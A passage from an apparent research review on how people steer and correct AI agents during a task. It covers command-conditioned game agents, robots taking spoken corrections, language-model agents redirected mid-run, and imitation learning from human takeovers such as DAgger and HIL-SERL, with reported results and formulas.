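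The agent would also pass some of the tests without being given a command. An agent that is trying to win will defend its base and keep its workers gathering, so it passes the tests for "defense" and "economy only" almost automatically. The agent passed the "harass" test in 15 of the 22 games in which it received that command, even though the command did not make it send more workers forward.

The last reason is that a command with no effect wins as often as the default, so the bandit learns little preference for it. In the final tenth of training, "offense" appeared in only 3 per cent of the plans against coacAI, which left the algorithm few outcomes to use in adjusting the multiplier. With the success rate at 79 per cent, each adjustment would in any case have been 0.0001.

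As a remedy, they propose estimating obedience during training as the intervention test did, by giving two different commands in the same state and comparing what follows. They have not yet trained an agent this way. It would require extra games for every command, but with this method the multiplier for "offense" would have risen until the army moved or the safeguard took effect.

### Where the extra wins came from

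The full system played better than an ordinary agent against three of 12 test opponents, with no significant difference against the other nine. For the comparison, Leenders and colleagues trained a second policy with the same learning algorithm, number of steps and opponents, but without the command objectives. Each agent played 100 games against each test opponent. Excluding draws, the full system raised the win rate from 1 to 34 per cent against the strongest opponent, from 55 to 97 per cent against obiBotKenobi, and from 61 to 93 per cent against a third.

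The bandit's ability to change strategy during play seems to have contributed little. When the researchers chose one combination for each opponent in advance and held it for the whole game, the agent did about as well against every opponent. Choosing the best combination for each opponent, instead of the best single one for all of them, added three percentage points on the games used to make the choice and nothing on fresh games. The bandit also rarely changed strategy. In 1,200 games it never changed the posture, and it changed the worker policy in four. It regularly switched the army type only against coacAI, where ranged units won every game and light units won about three quarters.

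The gain therefore came from both training with commands and a good choice of command. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because the ordinary agent also lacked the component that ties army type to the command. The ordinary agent fell behind against three opponents. Against two of them it built mostly ranged units, and the command-trained agent also did badly against those two when told to build ranged units. Telling it to build light units instead may account for much of the difference. The comparison also used only one training run per agent and one map, so some of the gap could be luck in training.

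The results still suggest that a person with this interface could raise or lower the agent's score considerably. Against five of the 12 opponents, the worst fixed combination scored between 0 and 50 per cent, and the best scored between 55 and 100 per cent.

### When a player gives the orders

In *Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a person does give the orders. The system is built for StarCraft II, a much larger commercial strategy game. The player talks to a language model, which reads a summary of the game and suggests a change of plan. For instance, when one player asked for an army of flying units, the model recommended two types to build. If the player approves the suggestion, the system changes the settings of a behaviour tree, a hand-written set of rules that turns a plan into individual actions. The player can still control units with the mouse and keyboard.

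This system does not learn by trial and error. Its programmers wrote rules in place of the training used in MicroRTS, and the agent can switch only to strategies they provided for. The system needs no training run, and the approval step lets the player catch a misunderstanding before it affects the game. But approval takes time, which a player under attack may not have.

Twelve people each played three games with the system and three without it, against the game's built-in opponent at the "very hard" setting. The four novices won none of their 12 games alone and five of 12 with help. The four intermediate players went from seven wins to nine, and the four experts won every game with and without it. The behaviour tree can play by itself, and no group used it without giving instructions, so some or all of the novices' wins may have come from the automation. On a five-point scale for how accurately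 it carried out instructions, the system scored above 4 with novices and intermediate players but only 2.8 with experts. Ma and colleagues think the experts' requests may have been too sophisticated for it.

### Spoken corrections to robots

Robots that take spoken corrections mostly learn by imitating recordings of people operating them, not from rewards, but their policies are still command-conditioned. Researchers usually split the work between two levels. The upper level selects a short instruction based on the scene, such as "pick up the sponge", and the lower level turns it into movement. A person can correct the robot by replacing the upper level's instruction.

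The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) works this way. Its upper level chooses a new instruction every four seconds. To correct the robot, the user says "stop" and then something like "move a bit to the left", which goes straight to the lower level. The robot can follow such small corrections because its training recordings contain them. During recording, its operators said aloud what they were about to do, including when recovering from a mistake. The researchers also watched early versions of the robot fail, noted the instructions they wished they could give it, and recorded the matching movements too. The recordings for one task, packing a bag, contain about 1,200 different phrases.

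Without help, the robot put one object into the bag in 65 per cent of trials, two in 20 per cent and all three in none. Spoken corrections raised success rates by 25 to 50 percentage points across the stages of this task, by 30 to 45 points in making trail mix and by 15 to 25 in cleaning a plate. After the researchers retrained the upper level on the corrections, the robot kept much of this improvement when it worked alone. But even with a person choosing the instructions, it was far from perfect. Shi and colleagues concluded that the lower level limited its performance.

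*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used simpler phrases. At each step, its model first predicts a movement in words, such as "move arm forward", then chooses the exact action based on that phrase, the task and the camera image. A person can press a key and type a different phrase. For the training data, a program compared the arm's recorded positions and described how it had moved, producing more than 2,500 phrases. Because each phrase matched what the arm did, a policy could predict the action better by using the phrase than by ignoring it. On test recordings, the model's average squared error fell from 23.6 to 17.8 when it received the correct phrase instead of its own guess.

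Belkhale and colleagues tested the robot on eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios. An earlier model without the phrases succeeded in 25 per cent of trials, and the new model in about 40 per cent. When a person corrected the phrases, the new model succeeded almost every time. It also followed unusual instructions, such as moving the arm away from a jar it was supposed to close.

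They then compared retraining on phrases with retraining on takeovers. After 30 corrected episodes per task, the model with phrases improved. The earlier model, retrained on the same number of episodes in which a person had taken over the arm, fell from 25 to 13 per cent. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that people steer the arm in ways that differ too much from the robot's training data, whereas a robot corrected by a phrase still moves in its usual way. The two starting models were different, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of correction.

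### Understanding "that's not trash"

In these systems the user has to speak in terms that the lower level knows. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let people say "that's not trash" or "I'm allergic to pickles" and leave the robot to work out what to do. Its upper level is a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The model chooses a new instruction every second, and immediately whenever the user speaks. Because it receives images of the scene, it can tell which object "that" refers to. A robot clearing a table put a bowl back down when the user said "that's not trash".

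Few recordings of robots contain remarks like these, so the researchers had another model invent them. For example, the model was shown a recording of the robot picking up lettuce and made up a request that could have led to it, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" A version of the robot's system trained without the invented remarks ignored clarifications and added ingredients that the user had ruled out.

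Each method had 20 trials on each of three tasks: clearing a table, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether the robot's instructions matched what the user wanted. Hi Robot's accuracy was more than 40 per cent higher than that of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, in the same role. A policy without an upper level did not react to interruptions. Even after training on the invented remarks, it often went back to clearing away everything. When an expert gave the instructions, the lower level carried them out almost flawlessly, so this robot, unlike the earlier bag-packing one, was limited mainly by how well it interpreted the request.

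Spoken feedback can also limit how a robot moves. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 overview, describes work in which the feedback updates a safety constraint. A separate controller enforces the constraint, so the robot's learned policy does not have to process it.

### Changing the task halfway through

A robot that interprets a new command correctly may still be in the wrong position to carry it out. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often simulated robots completed a new task when the user requested it after they had begun a different one. One policy succeeded in 7 per cent of episodes and another in 20 per cent. The first had learned from demonstrations of every task in the test, so a missing skill does not explain its failures. Those demonstrations begin from a normal starting position, but a robot interrupted mid-task may be reaching across the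 table holding the wrong object.

Zhang and colleagues therefore had the robot undo its work before starting again. The robot opened its gripper, ran its recent commands in reverse, and only then received the new instruction. Success rose from 7 to 91 per cent for one policy and from 20 to 100 per cent for the other, with no further training. When the user changed only the object ("the milk, not the butter"), the two policies succeeded in 71 and 47 per cent of episodes without the undo step and in all of them with it. The tests were all in simulation, and the robots had completed only three short sequences of movements before the instruction changed. Running commands in reverse also cannot undo some actions, such as pouring a drink.

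The switch is also slower than a direct command because a separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, watches the robot and rewrites its instructions. The robot stands still for about eight seconds during each call to that model.

These policies had more trouble with corrections about how to move than with corrections about what to do. In another test, a small error, constant within each episode but different between episodes, pushed the robot's arm off course, and the watching model gave advice such as "push right, slightly". One policy succeeded in 42 per cent of episodes without the advice and in 16 per cent when the advice was added to its instructions. It reacted to the added text but not to its meaning, and moved the same way when the advice was reversed.

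The researchers fixed this by giving such advice a separate input that goes only to the part of the network that produces movements. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot model with a similar division, whose separate branch for corrections stays off during normal operation. Zhang and colleagues also changed the training examples so that the same situation appeared with different advice and a different correct movement each time. The policy could no longer infer the correct movement from the situation alone and had to use the advice. With the same recorded episodes, this change raised success from 56 to 80 per cent when the error varied between episodes, and from 47 to 82 per cent when it was always the same. Pairing one situation with two commands, which Leenders and colleagues recommend as a test of obedience, is therefore also a way to teach it.

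## Do agents built on language models change course when interrupted?

The policy that Leenders and colleagues trained can follow 16 commands, whereas an agent built on a language model accepts any sentence as a command because it already works in text. A program sends the model its context, which contains the user's request and a record of what has happened since. The model replies with an action, such as a web search, a click or a change to a file. The program then runs a tool, which is the software that performs the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The language model is the policy, and a run of this loop from start to finish is an episode.

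### How a message reaches a running agent

Developers usually call redirecting the agent "steering". The program adds the user's message to the context before the next call to the model. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that works this way. The user can type at any moment without stopping the running tool or losing the work done so far, and the model receives the message when it chooses its next action. As with a new command in the strategy game, the network's weights do not change.

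How soon the message takes effect depends on the tool. A robot arm that makes ten decisions a second can respond almost at once, but a coding agent that has just started a 20-minute test of its program may not receive the message until the test ends. In OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, the user can interrupt some tools while they run. OpenClaw then records the interruption in the context and adds the message at the model's next decision. If a tool can't stop safely, the user has to wait. GitHub's developer guide *steering and queueing* describes how users can either send a message into the agent's current turn or hold it until that turn ends.

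Steering became a standard feature during 2026. According to *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI added a steer mode to Codex CLI, its command-line coding agent, in January and later made it the default. OpenAI's developer guide, *Mid-turn steering*, describes a version for the GPT-6 family that accepts an update while a response is still running. According to the guide, steering doesn't undo earlier actions, cancel tools that have already started or rewrite output that the application has already received.

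That leaves the model to work out what the message changes, what remains valid and what it must undo. In GitHub's example, a user asks an agent to rebuild a website's login system using sessions, then, while the agent is working, asks it to use tokens instead. Suppose the agent has already written a login form, a session store and some tests. The form can stay, but the store must be removed and the tests need changes. If the model overlooks a file, the old method remains in the program.

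The message stays in the context for the rest of the run, but the next run starts without it, so steering can help a run succeed without teaching the agent anything. Sen tried to carry lessons over by having the assistant save them in a file. Some of the lessons went out of date, but the assistant kept applying them and the code got worse. Sen removed the feature and now relies on a file of instructions that the user keeps current.

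### When users change their minds

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested whether models handle such messages well. They used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, the shop's management pages and a map. For each task, a language model wrote three pairs of an opening request and a later message:

- In an addition, the message supplies a missing detail.
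- In a revision, it corrects a mistake.
- In a retraction, it drops an unnecessary condition.

The opening request and the message together always mean the same as the original task, so the original answer still counts as correct.

The researchers first ran each opening request without interruption and counted the agent's actions. They then replayed the run up to 60 per cent of its length, inserted the message and let the agent continue. For comparison, they judged the uninterrupted run by the same final answer, though that agent never received the message. The table gives success rates calculated from their counts of paired runs.

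| Model | Addition: without → with message | Revision: without → with message | Retraction: without → with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

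Every model did better with the message, so all six can change course to some extent. The best finished only a little over half of the tasks, but it is hard to say how many of the failures the interruption caused, because the researchers didn't run the agents with the complete request from the start and these tasks are difficult without any interruption. All six models date from 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones.

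The retraction results are the least informative. Zou and colleagues meant every message to change the correct answer, so an agent that never received it should fail. But Opus succeeded in 30 per cent of the retraction runs without the message, so dropping the condition probably made no difference in many tasks. In five to ten of the 165 retraction tasks, depending on the model, the agent succeeded without the message but failed with it, though some of those cases may be chance differences between two runs.

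Agents that recovered usually did so quickly. After an addition, Opus had finished about 50 per cent of the tasks within ten actions and 55 per cent within 30. So someone who has redirected an agent and sees no progress after ten actions has little reason to keep waiting.

Agents seem to do worse when the same information comes in pieces. In another test, the opening request was incomplete, partly wrong and too restrictive, and three successive messages corrected it. After the third message, Opus finished 42 per cent of the tasks, DeepSeek 21 per cent and Mistral 14 per cent. All three did worse than with any kind of single message, although by then they had the information for the same 165 tasks.

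The evidence on timing is weaker. Opus succeeded more often when an addition came late in the run (57 per cent) than early (47 per cent), while Sonnet fell from 47 to 42 per cent. Zou and colleagues conclude that large models reuse their earlier work and smaller ones are hindered by it. But Haiku's published scores match DeepSeek's on every website at three of the four positions tested, and Qwen's match Mistral's at one, which suggests a copying error.

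One of the map tasks shows how an agent can receive a message and still act on an old assumption. The user asked how much longer it takes to walk to Carnegie Mellon University than to drive. After the agent requested directions from downtown Pittsburgh, the user added that the trip would start at Randyland, also in the city. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point on the page and reported the difference for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it replaced the starting point and had the map recalculate the routes before answering. The robots that Zhang and colleagues interrupted had a similar problem, since a new instruction was of little use while the gripper still held the wrong object.

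### Answering an earlier question

An agent can also do the new work correctly but then report the result of the old work. *STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The models had been trained with Search-R1, a reinforcement-learning method that lets a model alternate between reasoning and searching and rewards it for a correct final answer. The question never changes during that training.

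In an example from Thakur and colleagues, a user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for, and the model finds that it was the Harlem Globetrotters. The user then asks how many countries the team has played in. A model trained on fixed questions may find the number of countries but still answer with the team's name. Thakur and colleagues call this answer-target anchoring.

The test used questions that require several facts. GPT-5.4 turned each question into a chain of two to five smaller ones. The model was given the first, and the others were added one at a time while it was still working. Only the answer to the last one counted. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions. The two models are small, with three and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

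| Model and training | One complete question | Whole chain at the start | Chain arriving midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 | 33.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SteerSearch | 36.1 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Search-R1 | 41.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, SteerSearch | 42.3 | 38.7 | 44.6 |

With Search-R1 training, the smaller model lost about two thirds of its accuracy when the questions arrived midway. Interruption explains only part of that loss. Accuracy fell from 33.9 to 16.5 even when the model received the whole chain of questions at the start, so most of the difficulty was in keeping track of which question to answer. The four-billion-parameter model lost much less, and did slightly better when the questions arrived one at a time.

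SteerSearch, the training method that Thakur and colleagues developed, puts interruptions into the practice runs:

1. The model starts on the first question. After a random number of turns, between one and five, the program adds the next question. The random timing keeps the model from learning a schedule.
2. If the model answers before the last question has arrived, the program deletes that answer and leaves it out of the learning signal. Earlier reasoning and search results stay in the context.
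3. The model earns the reward only for a correct answer to the last question.

Of the 40,000 practice tasks, 24,000 were chains and the rest were ordinary questions, included so that the model wouldn't depend on interruptions. This training nearly tripled the smaller model's score on interrupted questions, from 11.1 to 31.3 per cent, and did not lower either model's average on ordinary ones. The deletion step matters because a finished answer strongly biases what the model does next. Accuracy fell further when the researchers left earlier answers in the context than when they left unfinished reasoning there.

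They also tried an extra reward for changing direction. A separate network, which doesn't change during training, measures how close a passage of the model's reasoning h is in meaning to the user's requests with the new message (p) and without it (n):

Δ = similarity(h, p) − similarity(h, n)

A positive Δ means the reasoning has moved towards the new request, and it increases the reward. Including Δ in the reward raised the smaller model's score from 31.3 to 39.6 per cent, but the larger model's only from 44.6 to 45.1 per cent.

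GPT-5.4 wrote the chains for training and testing, so the models might have learned only its style. To check, Thakur and colleagues tested them on about 200 conversations written by people, averaging 12 turns. Another language model judged the answers, which allows for differences in wording. SteerSearch raised accuracy from 12 to 26 per cent for the smaller model and from 6 to 30 per cent for the larger one. The improvement therefore carries over to human questions, though both models still answered most of them wrong.

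Larger models may need this training less. At seven billion parameters, it raised the score on interrupted questions from 15 to 43 per cent. At 14 billion, the Search-R1 model already scored 35 per cent without it, and the gain was under nine points. The study didn't test larger models, and commercial research assistants generally use much bigger ones.

### Notes that last for one action

In both of these studies, the user's messages change what the agent should do. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the goal the same and uses messages to bring a straying agent back to it. In one example, a search agent needs an actress's name as a step towards its answer. Its first search finds her, but the agent runs three more searches about the same film instead of moving on.

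Their supervisor is a second language model, which reads the question and the agent's full history after every step. It first judges, in about 0.3 seconds, whether the next action is likely to affect the outcome. If so, it reasons for about 30 seconds and writes a note of one to three sentences, which might give the exact search to run. The program shows the agent this note for its next action, then removes it. The note is a hint rather than a command, in the terms used for the memory card.

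Reinforcement learning trains the supervisor while the agent's weights stay fixed. The supervisor writes four different notes for the same point in an earlier run. The agent continues from that point twice with each note and twice without one, and the program compares the average scores. Suppose the agent averages 0.4 without a note and 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 with the four notes. The first note gets a positive learning signal and the last a negative one. The average size of the change, up or down, is (0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.2)/4, or 0.15. The quick judgment learns to rank situations by this number, so that the supervisor writes notes when they make the most difference.

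On seven sets of questions, the agent alone scored 42.7 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones. The trained supervisor raised this by 6.7 points with an average of 0.93 notes per task. Before training, it raised the score by only 1.8 points. In a team of five agents with separate roles, an untrained supervisor that had to review every message between agents lowered the score by 7.1 points and increased the number of turns from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the supervisor raised the team's score by 5.3 points in the same setting.

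These results make it plausible that a person could rescue a run with one short message at the right moment, but they don't show that people can pick the moment or write the message. The supervisor in every experiment was a model that read each step and had been trained on thousands of questions with known answers. A user who glances at the screen now and then has neither advantage, and the untrained supervisor's results suggest that sensible-sounding advice is not enough.

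The experiments may also underrate people. The supervisor had the same question and history as the agent, but a user often knows something the agent can't find out, such as which of two readings of the request the user intended. A user's message also normally stays in the context, so it can guide many later actions. If the message is wrong, it can mislead the agent in those actions too, while a bad note lasts for one action.

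### Training an agent to sort its own work

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report by the Apodex Team, describes a system trained to handle messages from users during long tasks. A main agent divides the job among helper agents and records the parts on a task board. Each entry lists the work to be done, who is doing it, which other entries it depends on and what evidence has come back. The system delivers a user's message before the main agent's next decision, and can wake the main agent to receive it while the helpers continue working.

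The training examples include corrected facts, new files, changed priorities, different methods, tighter deadlines, requests to pause or cancel, questions about progress and unrelated remarks. The right response depends on the message. For example, a user who has asked for a report comparing bus sales in three countries might send corrected figures for one of them halfway through. The main agent should then reopen that country's entry and the comparison that depends on it, inform the helper concerned and leave the other two countries alone. If the user only asks about progress, the agent should reply briefly and carry on. If the user now wants a report on trams, the system treats this as a new task but keeps any files that are still useful.

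The board makes it easier to decide what remains valid because it records the dependencies, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct them from a long history. But the board doesn't undo anything by itself, and the system can't return its files to an earlier state.

After learning from examples, the model is trained with reinforcement learning that also involves redirection. The method, PIVOT-RL, finds the point where a finished run started to go wrong, restores it, and has the model continue from there with a short corrective hint. The model does not receive these hints when the system is in use.

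It is unclear how well any of this works when a real user interrupts. The Apodex Team lists response to intervention among the qualities an evaluation should distinguish, but the published scores, which cover finance, science, mathematics, coding and other work, include no separate score for handling interruptions.

### Does steering save work?

The alternative to steering is to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. Vaughan considers this acceptable when the agent is fast and cheap, but wasteful when it is deep into a complicated change and went wrong minutes ago. Which option wastes less depends on how much of the earlier work can be kept.

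Suppose the new request would take N actions from scratch, and the agent has already taken m actions on the old one. A share v of those actions is still useful, and finding and undoing the rest takes u actions. The work that remains is then

steering: N − v × m + u
restarting: N

Steering takes fewer actions than starting again if the earlier actions that are still useful (v × m) outnumber the extra actions that steering requires (u). For example, if starting again would take 40 actions (N), the agent has already taken 24 (m) and steering adds 5 (u), then steering leaves 33 actions when half of the earlier work is still useful. When only a tenth is useful, steering leaves about 43, so it would be better to start again.

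Restarting also requires clean-up if the agent has changed files or web pages. Sen makes this easier by running each task on its own branch, a separate line of changes to the code that the user can discard as a whole. If the agent has already sent an email or placed an order, the user can't undo that this way, whichever option they choose.

None of these studies compared steering with a full restart in actions or money. Zou and colleagues do report actions and text, and in most cases the interrupted runs have slightly fewer actions than the uninterrupted ones or about as many. But the uninterrupted agents were pursuing an outdated request, so this does not compare steering with a restart. The counts for interrupted runs may also leave out the actions before the message, since Opus's successful runs after a revision average 7.2 actions, while 60 per cent of its average uninterrupted run would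 be nearly ten. Interruption also made some models write more. After an addition, Haiku produced 44 per cent more text on average, and it added the most in tasks that it failed with or without the message.

Shen and colleagues come closer to a useful comparison. They had the same supervising model write a plan before the agent started, write notes during the run, or check the answer at the end and send it back with comments if it was wrong. In the last case, the agent revised its answer instead of starting over, so this is a partial restart.

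| Supervisor's job | Change in score before training | Change in score after training | Agent's turns per task after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6.4 |
| Plan at the start | +1.0 | +3.2 | 8.8 |
| Notes during the run | +1.8 | +6.7 | 6.2 |
| Check at the end | −1.1 | +2.2 | 6.8 |

Notes during the run produced the largest improvement, and the agent took slightly fewer turns than it did alone. But that count excludes the supervisor's work. The supervisor gave nearly one note per task, at 30 seconds each, so some of the effort moved from the agent to the supervisor. A human supervisor also has to watch the run.

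The formula also assumes that a steered agent is as likely to succeed as a fresh one, which is far from true for the smaller model with Search-R1 training. It answered 33.9 per cent of questions correctly when it received the complete question at the start, but only 11.1 per cent when the parts arrived midway. A user of that model would do better to write out the full question and start again, even if every earlier search was useful. After SteerSearch training, the same model scored 36.1 per cent with the complete question and 31.3 per cent when steered. The four-billion-parameter model did better when steered, scoring 44.6 per cent against 42.3 per cent with the complete question. This doesn't prove that interruption helps, because the smaller questions may have broken the problem into easier steps. But the result suggests that a model trained to handle new messages can keep its earlier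 searches without losing accuracy.

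## How does an agent learn from a correction made while it acts?

A language-model agent that a person corrects with a message during one run may need the same message in the next, unless it trains on the correction. The simplest way to train on a correction is imitation learning. A program records the situations a person met and the actions they took, then trains a policy to predict the action from the situation. Researchers call this behaviour cloning when the recordings are complete demonstrations made in advance.

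### Why a good copy goes wrong

Suppose the robot arm copies a person's way of inserting the memory card, and picks a wrong movement in one of every thousand situations from the recordings. An attempt lasts a hundred steps, so about one attempt in ten will contain a mistake. A wrong movement can tilt the card to an angle that appears in none of the recordings, where the policy hasn't learned what to do. If the arm then stays lost until the attempt ends, it spends an average of 4.9 of its hundred steps lost. In a task of 200 steps the average is 18.8, nearly four times as many, because doubling the length roughly doubles both the chance of a mistake and the number of steps left after it.

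Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general limit. If a copy errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, and no step costs more than 1, its total cost J over T steps satisfies

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

In some tasks the extra cost really does grow with the square of the length. Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

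1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy runs, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches.
3. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and returns to the second step.

After a few rounds the data include tilted cards and the movements that straighten them. Apart from a constant, the limit becomes

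J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. If an expert could always straighten the card in five extra steps, u would be 5. A learner that errs once in a thousand steps would then lose half a step in a 100-step attempt and one step in a 200-step attempt. But if a wrong movement bends the card, nobody can save the attempt, so u can be as large as T and the limit grows with T² again.

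The guarantee also requires a lot from the expert, because it applies to the best policy found over a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, which would be about 500 here. Experiments with people use far fewer rounds.

Later theory has made plain copying look better in some settings and worse in others. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied copies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gives the expert's action. They proved that the gap in reward between copy and expert grows only linearly with episode length if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and the learner uses the same rule at every step. Under those conditions, corrections do not in general improve on copying. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap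 did not widen with longer episodes after they adjusted the reward for length. People are less consistent than these experts, and when an expert varies at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

Copying errors can be an even bigger problem for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, as a robot arm's movements are, these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physically stable system. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a better learning procedure cannot prevent this by itself, so the data or the form of the policy has to change. Expert data that cover a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem, and corrections are one way to collect such data.

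### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger suits an expert that is a program, but people find it hard to say what they would have done while something else is steering. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is so for driving. In DAgger's general form, a weighted coin toss at every step decides whether the car follows the expert or the learner. If the learner is always chosen, the person gets no feedback, because turning the wheel does nothing. If control keeps switching, the car seems to respond late and the person overcorrects, as pilots sometimes do when trying to steady an aircraft. The program then records the overcorrections as correct actions.

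HG-DAgger, or "human-gated" DAgger, lets the person decide when to take control instead of leaving it to a coin toss. The learner drives until the person sees it heading for danger. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The program adds the person's actions during these recoveries to the original demonstrations and retrains the policy after each round.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where a car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. Every method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, and trained for five more rounds with about 2,000 new actions in each. In simulation, the car trained with HG-DAgger learned to stay on the road and avoid collisions faster and more steadily than one trained with DAgger or with more cloning. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the learner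 had control more of the time, and the researchers suspect that the apparent lag had made the person's answers worse. In HG-DAgger's last round, they could not collect the full 2,000 actions because the car rarely needed the person to take over. They also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver.

The policy was a group of networks, and each time the person took over, the program also recorded how much the networks' outputs differed. It averaged the last quarter of these records to set a threshold for recognising situations that the finished policy was likely to handle badly.

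HG-DAgger depends on a person who can spot danger and react in time. It also trains the policy to copy the person's actions regardless of their results, so if the person's recovery is slow or clumsy, the policy learns to recover the same way. The policy learns nothing from the stretches it drove well by itself.

### Judging a correction by its result

HIL-SERL, the system that Luo and colleagues used for the memory card, takes its takeovers from HG-DAgger but learns from them by reinforcement learning. A person's movement then gains value only if it leads towards success. Training has six parts:

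1. **Defining success.** The operator spends about five minutes collecting examples for the image classifier that gives the sparse reward. The classifier is usually more than 95 per cent accurate, and the operator can add examples of whatever it gets wrong.
2. **Demonstrating.** The operator's 20 to 30 demonstrations go into a store called the demonstration buffer.
3. **Practising with help.** The robot attempts the task, and the operator takes over with the 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to do something it cannot recover from.
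4. **Storing the steps.** The robot's own steps go into a second store, the practice buffer. The operator's corrections go into both.
5. **Learning.** Each batch of training data comes half from one buffer and half from the other. The networks train while the robot keeps working, and the robot regularly receives the latest version.
6. **Withdrawing help.** The operator steps in less often, and for shorter periods, as the robot improves.

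Sampling equally from the demonstration and practice buffers keeps the human data from becoming a small share of each batch. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the practice buffer has grown to 30,000, each demonstration step is ten times as likely to enter a batch as each practice step.

The value function is a network called the critic, which trains by reducing this loss:

L(φ) = E[ ( Q_φ(s, a) − ( r + γ E[Q_φ̄(s′, a′)] ) )² ]

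- Q_φ(s, a) is the critic's estimate for movement a in situation s, and φ stands for its weights.
- r is the reward, s′ is the situation that followed, and γ is the discount factor.
- a′ is a movement that the current policy might make in s′, and the inner E is an average over such movements.
- Q_φ̄ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, which keeps the target steady.
- The outer E is an average over the batch.

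The loss is the squared difference between the critic's estimate and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Minimizing it makes the same correction as the Q-learning formula for the tilted card, except that the target uses the policy's chosen action instead of the highest-valued one, because an arm has too many possible movements to search for the best.

Suppose the operator straightens the card and pushes it in. The last movement earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, so its target is 1. Once the critic has learned this and the policy can make that last push, the target is 0.99 × 1 for the movement before it and about 0.98 for the one before that. Value thus spreads back from the success to the movement that straightened the card. If the card had jammed after the operator's correction, the targets would have stayed near zero. The policy is trained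 to choose movements to which the critic assigns high values, with a bonus for variety so that it keeps exploring.

Because a′ comes from the policy, a correction gains its full value only if the policy can finish the task from where the correction ends. This is one reason to let the robot try again after a short correction. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left it to explore. They also warn against long takeovers in which the operator repeatedly completes the task, because these can make the critic's estimates too high.

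### What the corrections added

HIL-SERL learned 12 skills and succeeded in all 100 test trials of each. Each skill took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, except fitting a timing belt onto its pulleys, which took 6 hours. Policies that learned by imitation succeeded in 49.7 per cent of trials on average. The table shows seven of the skills.

| Task | Hours of training | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Time per attempt: imitation | Time per attempt: HIL-SERL |
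|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |

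For most tasks, the imitation policy trained with HG-DAgger on the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers, so the comparison mainly tests how the agent learns from corrections. The exceptions were flipping and Jenga, where the imitation policy was trained to copy 200 and 50 demonstrations, respectively. A perfect score in 100 trials is strong evidence but does not prove that the skill never fails, because a policy that fails 3 per cent of the time would still pass all 100 about one time in 20. The researchers also did not test the skills in unfamiliar surroundings.

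HIL-SERL's robots also worked faster, because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one, while imitation does nothing to favour quicker attempts. At ten decisions a second and a γ of 0.99, inserting the card in 4.8 seconds is worth 0.62 at the start of the attempt, and inserting it in 8.3 seconds is worth 0.43.

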